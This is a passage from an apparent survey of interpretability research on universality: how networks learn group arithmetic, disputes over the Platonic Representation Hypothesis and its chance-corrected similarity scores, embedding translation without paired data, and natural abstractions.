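Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use a version of this method for every finite group. The proposal uses *representations* in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix for their combination. An *irreducible* representation does not split into smaller ones, and each finite group has a known, finite list of them. For addition modulo 113, they are the trivial representation and the rotations at the 56 frequencies.

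In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is greatest for the identity matrix, which the product equals when c is the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues first studied a network trained on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which form a group called S₅. S₅ has six irreducible representations apart from the trivial one, and this network used two. The *sign* representation assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The *standard* representation assigns each rearrangement a 4 × 4 matrix. Together, these two representations explained 85% of the variance in the network's scores.

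They then trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the rearrangements of five and of six objects, and the even rearrangements of five. For each group they used two architectures and four random starting points, or seeds. In every case, a few representations accounted for at least 93% of the variance in the input and output weights. The evidence for the multiplication step was weaker. The product ρ(a)ρ(b) accounted for only 8% to 17% of the variance in the neurons' activity, though removing the product ruined performance.

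The choice of representations varied from seed to seed. Over 50 seeds on S₅, networks most often learned the sign and standard representations, sometimes learned others, and never learned the six-dimensional one. They often learned five-dimensional representations, and they learned the standard representation clearly more often than the standard-sign representation, though both are four-dimensional. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn nothing above four dimensions, and the choice between the two four-dimensional representations to be arbitrary. Transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

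Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports *weak universality*, because the networks follow the same principles, but counts against *strong universality*, because they implement those principles somewhat arbitrarily.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) questioned whether even the algorithm was the same. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they called Nanda's method the *clock* and described another, the *pizza*, in networks that add numbers modulo 59. These networks had a simplified attention layer that gives every input the same weight, so it can only average the positions of a and b.

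On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. So does the midpoint between 12 and 4, and both pairs add up to 4. The direction of the midpoint therefore reveals the sum without any multiplication of coordinates. The method fails for opposite numbers, though. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The pizza's score for a candidate c is

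|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, and the second is the clock's score. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of the simplified networks, this formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A standard transformer's scores depended much less on the distance between a and b. As the researchers gradually strengthened attention, networks switched from pizza to clock.

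Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict measure. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They model the input to each first-layer neuron as

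cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal for every neuron, the neurons depend only on the sum of the two positions on the circle. All possible inputs then form a flat disc, as the pizza account predicts. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons keep the positions of a and b separate, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A clock, in which the first layer receives the angle of the sum, cannot occur under this model.

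They downloaded one pizza network and one clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found a disc in both. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation among neurons that shared a frequency. Hundreds of newly trained networks also produced discs, except those with a design that feeds in a and b separately, which produced the torus. Since the disc is a flattened version of the torus, they suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one shared shape or a linear projection of it.

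This is strong evidence that the first layers of the two kinds of network work nearly the same way. The difference in their output scores still needs an explanation, so the evidence doesn't show that the networks are identical. The two papers partly disagree about how much two computations can differ and still count as one algorithm, and more data will not resolve that.

### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over rearrangements. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the S₅ and S₆ experiments with the same architecture and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, they found neurons that detect *cosets*, which are sets of related rearrangements, such as all those that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

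Suppose b moves the card in place 1 to place y, and a moves the card in place x to place 5. Applying b and then a moves a card from place 1 to place 5 only if x and y are the same place. A neuron can check this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places and subtracting the value of y from the value of x. If the result is zero, the combination belongs to the coset, and if the neuron fires, it does not. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and finishing places identifies the rearrangement.

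Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. Over 99% of the neurons responded at least partly to cosets, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the remaining neurons had no effect on accuracy in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. On the coset account, the network needs extra neurons with the signs reversed because a ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs. The account therefore predicts that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, and doing so reduced the loss to far below its original level. According to Stander and colleagues, the matrix account does not predict this improvement.

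Two teams could find different algorithms in such similar networks because, for the standard representation, the two algorithms give nearly the same scores. One can write a rearrangement of five cards as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, whose trace is the number of cards that stay in place. The trace for a candidate c is the number of cards that c and the correct answer send to the same place. The standard representation leaves out a constant part of this matrix, which lowers every trace by 1, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer that is wrong by one swap scores 2. A network that counts shared cosets gives these answers 5 and 3. Its scores therefore correlate perfectly with the traces even if it never multiplies a matrix.

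The weights are ambiguous for a related reason. A function that is constant on each coset is often a combination of only a few irreducible representations. Researchers will find a few large components if they decompose the weights into representations, and a few distinct values if they sort the same weights by coset.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card, and rearranging the cards rearranges the vectors. Each neuron's values come from projecting these vectors onto a line. Each neuron therefore uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and has constant values on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had. A complete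 circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors.

This explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than its counterpart of the same dimension. The standard one needs at least 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the size of these smallest sets also reproduces the order of how often networks had learned them. The explanation came after the observations, but it is a good one because the sizes come from the mathematics of the group and not from the networks.

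Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds its other scores. They then calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the gap is larger than the possible difference, the real network must give the right answer. Because the idealised network is symmetric, one calculation covers every input, so the proof takes less time than checking all 14,400 pairs.

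| Method, on 100 networks trained on S₅ | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the unified explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Proof from cosets alone | 0% | Not reported |

Although the average was 50.4%, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. Many of the networks where the proof failed differed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify, such as missing some of the required pairs of vectors. The zero result for the coset explanation does not refute it, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn it into a proof and may have made overly cautious assumptions.

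They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results changed in the same directions. The interventions could have counted against the coset account, but they were only weak evidence for it. Proofs of this kind therefore seem the best way to settle such disputes in small networks. Such proofs have also exposed gaps in other explanations. Zhong and colleagues had tested what the pizza network's neurons compute by running every input, but had not explained how the neurons compute it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) fills that gap by showing that the neurons together approximate an integral.

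### Deriving the frequencies

The studies discussed so far describe what networks learned. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), by Depen Morwani and colleagues, derives it from the principle of maximizing the *margin*, the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong answer. A network can widen this gap by enlarging its weights, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same overall size. Morwani and colleagues proved that for a network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation function, the solution with the largest margin uses the irreducible representations that Chughtai and colleagues had observed. For modular addition, that solution uses every frequency.

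The modulo-5 example shows why every frequency helps. With one frequency, some wrong answers score much higher than others, and the margin depends on the highest wrong score. With both frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5. For any odd modulus n, adding the cosines at all (n − 1)/2 frequencies also gives every wrong answer a score of −0.5.

This derivation, one of the most compact in interpretability, predicts an exact number of frequencies from only a group, an architecture and the principle that training favours large margins. For a modulus of 113, it predicts 56 frequencies, but Nanda's transformer used five.

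*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prediction holds for networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number, which learn all the frequencies. Networks that have more layers or learn their own vectors for the numbers use only a few. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

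They do have a theory of how many frequencies are enough. If m frequencies are chosen at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The highest possible score is m, so δ is the margin as a share of that score. For a modulus of 113, a margin of one tenth and a probability of one half, four frequencies are enough. Requiring a margin of one half raises the number to 12. The theory gives an exact number only after someone chooses a margin, but it implies that a number proportional to the logarithm of n is enough. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve as the modulus grew.

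McCracken and colleagues compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The researchers first expected networks to use exact remainders when the modulus has factors. The networks did so only partly, so the researchers widened the theory to include "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on a frequency's circle. Any neuron that follows a wave is active on such a set, so this part of the theory adds little to the observation that neurons follow waves. The logarithmic growth is better evidence, because that prediction could have failed.

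Morwani's result describes the best solution but doesn't show that training reaches it. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that representations emerge early in training, before the network's scores grow large.

### How far universality extends

The evidence for weak universality is good in these tasks, especially for networks that arrange numbers in circles or use a few representations of a group. The evidence that networks share complete algorithms is weaker, since the best explanation of S₅ networks covers only about half of them. Researchers also risk defining the shared family so broadly that every network belongs to it. The universality claim is most useful where it leads to numerical predictions, such as how many neurons a representation needs.

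Strong universality fails, but some of the failures were inevitable. When the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other without changing the task. No frequency is better than the rest, so which ones a network learns can depend only on chance in the starting weights or the choice of training examples. The differences between S₅ networks are more informative because the representations of S₅ differ in size and in the resources they require, yet networks trained on the same task still learned different ones.

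The theory extends to some new tasks. An earlier study had found that transformers trained on multiplication modulo a prime used all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. But multiplication becomes addition when each nonzero number is rewritten as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this relabelling to extend the account of addition to a transformer trained on multiplication. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, finding the pattern depends on choosing the right labels, but here group theory supplies them in advance. *From Symmetry to Invariance* (2026) extends the approach to finite fields, which have both addition and multiplication.

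It is less clear whether networks learn a group's broader structure. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested for concepts such as the identity element and subgroups, and found hints that networks trained on modular addition capture that a + b = b + a.

A language model's method is harder to predict, even when the mathematics of the task is known. Adding months is addition modulo 12, so group theory suggests rotations with a period of 12 or one of its factors, but Llama-3.1-8B adds months with the mechanism it uses for decimal sums. It learned this task alongside many others, and the task's structure alone did not determine its method. Most of what language models learn has no equivalent of a group's list of representations, so researchers studying whether large models converge have to compare them without knowing in advance what they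 might share.

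## Whether large models converge on the same representation

Most researchers test whether large models converge by comparing how two models arrange the same inputs, for example by checking whether two photographs that one model places close together are also close together in the other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models increasingly agree in this way. They hypothesize that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, as models see only images and text.

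### How the alignment score works

Researchers cannot compare two models' activation vectors entry by entry, because the widths differ and the neurons have no common order. Huh and colleagues instead compare each model's *kernel*, a table of the similarity between every pair of inputs:

K(i, j) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's vector for input i. The comparison between a vision model and a language model uses captioned images. The vision model's table covers the images, and the language model's table covers the captions in the same order.

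They then find the k nearest neighbours of each item in each model. Their score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

s = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If four of the ten images nearest to a photograph of a lighthouse have captions among the ten nearest to the photograph's own, that photograph and caption score 0.4.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with various designs, objectives and training data. Models that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. The paper also compared language and vision models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, measuring alignment by how much each item's 10 nearest neighbors overlapped between two models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it aligned with the vision models, and better vision models also aligned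 more with the language models.

The highest alignment scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with most of the difference unexplained. The hypothesis did not imply a particular score, so 0.16 could neither confirm nor refute it.

### The argument for a shared endpoint

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. The more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them. Larger models are also more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. These are reasons to expect models' representations to become more similar with scale, but we can't infer from them how much more similar.

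A more exact argument concerns an idealised world made of separate events. Each modality observes every event through a one-to-one function, so each image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. A *contrastive* learner sees pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its best solution satisfies

f(xₐ) · f(x_b) = log [P(xₐ, x_b) / (P(xₐ)P(x_b))] + c

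where P(xₐ, x_b) is the probability that the two observations occur close together and c is a constant. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* of the pair. If snow and ice occur together four times as often as they would by chance, for example, it is log 4. Because the observations correspond one-to-one with events, the probabilities are the same for images and for text. Both learners therefore arrive at the same kernel.

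A small test with real data produced two sets of similarities between colours, one from how often the colours occur together in images and the other from language models. Both sets resembled the similarities people perceive.

The one-to-one assumption is false for most data. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no photograph shows the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that the amount of information two modalities share may limit their alignment, and they found that more detailed captions improved alignment. But without an estimate of that limit, a supporter of convergence can attribute any shortfall to missing information.

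Researchers also disagree about what representations would converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading is enough for universality, which requires networks to learn the same thing, whether or not that thing is reality.

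### Correcting for chance

A similarity score between two models means little without knowing what unrelated models would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline depends on the measure. When the measure is the overlap between each input's k nearest neighbours in the two models, unrelated models have an expected score of k/(n − 1) for n inputs, or about 0.01 in the Wikipedia test. This baseline does not depend on the models' width.

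Width does affect *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which is a widely used measure of how well two whole kernels match. Let K̄ be a kernel after subtracting the average vector from every input's vector. Then

CKA = Σ K̄_A(i, j) K̄_B(i, j) / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖)

where the sum covers all pairs of inputs and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For unrelated random vectors, this score grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs. Larger models are usually wider, so they can seem more aligned without having more in common.

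Depth has a similar effect. Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 100.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They took a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold τ and rescaled the real score s:

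calibrated score = max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

The correction turns a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 into 0.14. After it was applied, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and calls this weaker claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

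### Disputes about the correction

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can remove a real trend. (Several of them also wrote the survey of superposition cited earlier.) The chance value of CKA for one pair of layers is

√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

where P_A and P_B are the numbers of dimensions that the two layers effectively use. Some layers use many more dimensions than others. Suppose the best score, 0.40, comes from a pair of layers with a chance value of 0.10, while another pair scores 0.32 with a chance value of 0.30. The threshold will be close to 0.30, because shuffled data usually score highest on the second pair. The best score is then judged by the chance value of layers that did not produce it.

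A rank correlation measured how consistently CKA rose with language model size in four model families. A value of 1 means that every increase in size raised CKA.

| Language model family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In comparisons of only the middle layers or only the last layers, the corrected trend kept its original sign in all four families. Convergence in whole kernels is therefore still an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results cover only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend on their own.

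The neighbour trend is also less secure than it looks, because it can depend on how the activations are prepared. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping for BLOOMZ's middle layers, the trend in neighbour overlap changed from 0.84 to −0.92, so overlap fell with model size instead of rising.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that only local structure converges. For each model, it finds the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and then counts how many links two models share. This overlap remained after the correction in all 204 pairs of vision and language models and generally rose with model size. But a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour,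 and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links agreed more often than chance in most pairs, but it is not established that their agreement changes with model size. The overlap therefore mostly reflects nearest neighbours and adds little evidence of global agreement.

You et al. have better evidence about distances. They gave each neighbour shared by two models less weight the more the models disagreed about its distance. At one setting, a 10% disagreement reduces the weight to 0.39, and the overall score fell to 39% of its unweighted value. Any stricter rule must lower the score, so the drop alone proves little. The stronger evidence is that the score also rose less steeply with model size as the rule became stricter. As models get larger, they agree more about which inputs are related, but their agreement about how far apart those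 inputs are grows much less.

### Identical features, different packing

Low similarity scores can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that networks with identical features can look dissimilar if they pack those features differently. Suppose two networks each store features A, B, C and D in two dimensions, as pairs pointing in opposite directions. The first network pairs A with B and C with D, while the second pairs A with C and B with D. If only one feature is active at a time, a ReLU recovers all four features perfectly from either network.

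The networks have a CKA of 0.5 on four inputs that each activate a different feature. If the inputs were matched at random, the two arrangements would coincide a third of the time, giving a CKA of 1, and the CKA would otherwise be 0.5. The average is 2/3, so these two networks score below chance even though they have the same features.

In toy models of superposition, separately trained networks arranged their features differently when their inputs were uncorrelated. A kernel measures the features and their arrangement jointly, so networks could share the same features and still have different kernels. Researchers would need to recover the features themselves to find out whether they are universal.

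### Coarse and fine agreement

The original test used only 1,024 images, so a photograph's ten nearest neighbours could be very different from it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with many more candidates. For a photograph of a car, a vision model's nearest neighbours may then be other cars in the same pose, while a language model's are captions about the same make of car, so the two sets don't match even though both are sensible.

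For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of candidates instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

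Shi and colleagues agree that a larger set makes the test finer, so they do not treat the fall in overlap as refuting the earlier result. They measured how quickly the overlap falls for different kinds of pairs as the set grows from 256 to 16,384 images. They fitted the overlap as a power of the number of images, and the exponent determines how much it is expected to change when the set grows tenfold.

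| Models compared | Exponent | Change in overlap when the set grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds | −0.01 | falls by 2% |
| Different vision models | −0.21 | falls by 38% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | falls by 73% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | falls by 90% |

This table is more useful than a single verdict on convergence. Copies of one model agree in fine detail, and the agreement becomes coarser as the models and their data differ more.

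Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend reported in 2024 continued in newer language models. It partly did when they measured ability by commonsense completion or the prediction of Wikipedia text. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, however, alignment seemed to level off, and the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average. The vision models stayed the same throughout, so they may have limited alignment, although it levelled off with all four sizes of the vision model DINOv2. Researchers have rarely tested the hypothesis on models released after it was proposed, as this study did.

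Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. On a standard set of photographs, longer captions improved alignment between vision and language models up to about 100 to 250 words, then stopped helping. Vision and language models agreed 83% to 92% as much as two vision models did when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest differences between images, but only 51% to 58% as much on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances.

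### Translation without paired examples

If two models organise texts in nearly the same way, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without seeing the same text encoded by both. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this with *text embeddings*, single vectors that each represent a whole passage. They call the underlying claim the *Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which covers models with the same objective and modality but different data and designs.

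Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million vectors from each model, computed from two separate sets of texts. One small network per model converts its vectors into a shared space, and another converts them back. The training has four aims:

- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from real ones to a second network that tries to tell them apart.
- A vector converted into the shared space and back should return to its starting point.
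- So should a vector translated into the other model's space and back.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between vectors.

The first aim makes the translated collection look realistic as a whole, but it cannot ensure that each text goes to the right place. A translator could swap texts about cats with texts about dogs and still produce a realistic collection. The last aim helps rule out such swaps, as long as texts about cats and texts about dogs relate differently to the other texts.

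Jha and colleagues tested the translators on new texts, in batches of 8,192. For each translated vector, they ranked the target model's real vectors by how close they were to it. With a perfect translator, the correct vector would always rank first, while guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096.

| Translation | Cosine similarity to correct vector | Correct vector ranked first | Average rank |
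|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 2.88 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 2.56 |
| CLIP to Granite | 0.74 | 72% | 4.46 |
| Granite to CLIP | 0.78 | 35% | 227 |
| GTE to CLIP | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 |

The ranks are better evidence than the cosine similarities, because a baseline that matched Granite's vectors to GTE's reached a cosine similarity of 0.85 while getting essentially none of the matches right. Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, share the same underlying network, BERT, and comparing their vectors without any translation found the right match at least 99% of the time. Translations among these three are therefore weak evidence of convergence. For the other 14 translations between text-only models, the correct vector ranked first 82% to 100% of the time, which is striking.

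Translation was less accurate on unfamiliar material. On medical records, translations between text models with different underlying networks ranked the correct vector first between 1% and 60% of the time. CLIP learned from images as well as text, and translations between it and either GTE or E5 almost never ranked the correct vector first.

The experiment meets two of the three conditions for a risky test set out earlier. Jha and colleagues stated a definite conjecture, and anyone who thought that each model develops its own geometry would have expected the experiment to fail. Its success was not wholly unexpected, since researchers had already matched word vectors across languages without a dictionary. The experiment does not meet the third condition, because failure would not have counted clearly against the conjecture. The training is unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several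 attempts. In one case, when they did not tune the training settings, the average rank was 4,012, about the same as guessing. A team that got this result could have blamed the method and tried again.

The weak results with CLIP illustrate the problem. CLIP's objective and data differ from those of the text models, so the strong hypothesis as stated does not cover it. Jha and colleagues treat the partial successes as promising and describe their results as a "lower bound" on what translation can achieve. Poor translation therefore does not count against the hypothesis, even though good translation counts as support. A fairer test would first use paired texts to find the best possible translation between two models, then set a threshold for how close the unpaired method should come to it.

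### Neurons and dictionary directions

Similarity scores and translation concern whole vectors. Universality originally concerned the parts of a network, which match less closely across models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs.

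This is strong evidence against universal neurons but weak evidence against universal features. If a model stores features along directions that involve many neurons, a second model can have the same features with none of the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders should in principle be able to find such shared features, because they look for directions.

Autoencoders disagree with one another even when they are trained on the same model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the random starting point. For a dictionary of about 131,000 directions from Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the directions appeared in both versions. Because the model was identical, this disagreement comes entirely from the autoencoders. Anyone who uses dictionaries to compare two models needs this figure as a baseline, since a 30% overlap between the two models'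 dictionaries would be no evidence that the models differ.

The subspaces that groups of directions span seem to be more stable than the individual directions. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual dictionary features varied between training runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Curved features may explain why. Ten directions describe Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count, and each covers a range of counts along a curve in a six-dimensional space. Another dictionary might divide the same curve at different points, giving ten different directions in the same space.

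Circuits may show a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues also cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed, which resembles weak universality in group arithmetic. As there, the risk is that a claim about subspaces or algorithms is easier to satisfy than one about directions or neurons. Large enough subspaces will always overlap, so researchers who claim agreement need to fix the dimension in advance and compare the overlap with that of random subspaces of the same size.

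### Shared data and shared designs

Models may converge because they are trained in similar ways on similar data, rather than because they learn about a common reality. Large language models learn from much of the same internet text, and most have similar designs and objectives. Image captions also come from the internet, and people wrote both the captions and the text. Koepke and colleagues attribute the coarse agreement between vision and language models to overlapping internet data, though they do not test this.

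The existing evidence is mixed. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which learn from images with captions, aligned with language models better than other vision models did. The alignment fell when CLIP was trained further on labelled images without captions. Training data and objectives therefore affect alignment directly. The three BERT-based embedding models are compatible, which shows how much agreement a shared starting point can produce.

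Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found in 2015 that they could use a simple learned layer to connect the early layers of a network trained on photographs of objects to the later layers of one trained on scenes. The combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Compatible representations therefore don't require identical training data, although both image collections contained photographs that people chose to take.

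Sharing a design and training data does not guarantee convergence either, since networks trained on the same group often learned different representations of it. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that networks that learn to predict the same environment do converge, but with limits that depend on their architecture.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that activation vectors depend on the inputs as much as on the model, so differences between models are unlikely to explain alignment completely. Two models may represent photographs of animals similarly but abstract paintings differently. A trend measured on 1,024 Wikipedia images therefore depends partly on those images.

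A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could train pairs of models, with the same or different designs, on datasets that overlap completely, partly or not at all, and compare the nearest 1% of neighbours. If shared data causes the convergence, agreement should increase with the overlap. If the world's structure causes it, pairs trained on separate datasets should agree nearly as well as those trained on shared data, once both models are good enough. The experiment would still not remove the influence of human authors. That would require data that people did not write or select, such as measurements from automatic sensors.

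### Whether anyone can predict the amount

At present, universality mostly describes agreement that researchers have already found. The claim that models learn the same things does not imply an overlap of 0.16, a 73% fall when the test set grows tenfold, or a 30% match between dictionaries. Someone who knew only the hypothesis in 2024 could have predicted that better models would agree more. That prediction did well on the models available then and less well on later ones. Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of training should explain, which seems the right role for them.

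The beginnings of such a theory exist in very simple networks. Shi and colleagues studied a *linear autoencoder*, which compresses an input and reconstructs it without any nonlinear step. In one dimension, it multiplies the input by e and then by w, and perfect copying requires

we = 1

The weights can be e = 1 and w = 1, or e = 2 and w = 1/2, and more data cannot distinguish these solutions. With very small training steps, e² − w² stays at its starting value, so the random starting weights determine which solution the network reaches. Weight decay penalises e² + w², which pushes the weights towards equal size. With several dimensions, two runs without weight decay stretch the dimensions by different amounts, so the distances between points differ from one run to the other.

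The experiments matched this account. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on distances, however large the finite training set was. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once the training set contained about 4,000 examples.

A second result concerns two contrastive objectives. If D is the squared distance between two inputs under the first objective, the theory implies that under the second it approaches

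2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting of the training and e is now the base of natural logarithms. This formula compresses large distances but keeps their order. Two learners should therefore come to agree exactly on which distances are larger while disagreeing permanently on their sizes. Before the runs, the researchers calculated that about 14 billion examples would be enough for 90% of pairs to agree on the full order of distances among eight test inputs. At 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs did. This is the kind of prediction that universality lacks, with a definite kind of agreement, a number and a condition.

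It has not carried over to ordinary networks. In image classifiers, several predictions recorded in advance were wrong. One was that networks trained without weight decay would agree unreliably on neighbours, but with the larger training set all 96 pairs agreed. In pretrained vision and language models, allowing any order-preserving change of distances explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a linear rescaling did, so these models must differ in some other way.

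*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions for convergence. It concerns networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another view, such as two crops of the same photograph. According to its theorem, certain networks of this type learn the same representation up to a rotation if their modalities depict the same world and their paired views connect the same states of that world. Researchers can then vary the views to raise or lower alignment. The paper reports that good views improved alignment and that alignment followed a scaling law.

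The theorem covers one family of training methods, and ordinary language models are not trained with them. For those models, a researcher can use the exponents that Shi and colleagues measured to guess that two copies of a model will agree in detail and that a vision model will match a language model only roughly. But those measurements were of such pairs, and nobody has derived the exponents from the models' data, objectives or designs.

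## Natural latents, a theorem in search of data

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason why different models would learn similar representations. The idea is that the world has only a few good summaries, so capable learners end up with the same ones. The hypothesis combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true.

- *Abstractability*: the information about a system that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system.
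- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners find roughly the same summaries.
- *Human compatibility*: these summaries include the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Abstractability is a claim about the world, so researchers could test it without studying any learner. Wentworth's slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, give an example in which the strongest pattern of covariance has a value of about 598,000, the next 121 and the third 0.19. A single number would capture nearly all the covariance in such a system.

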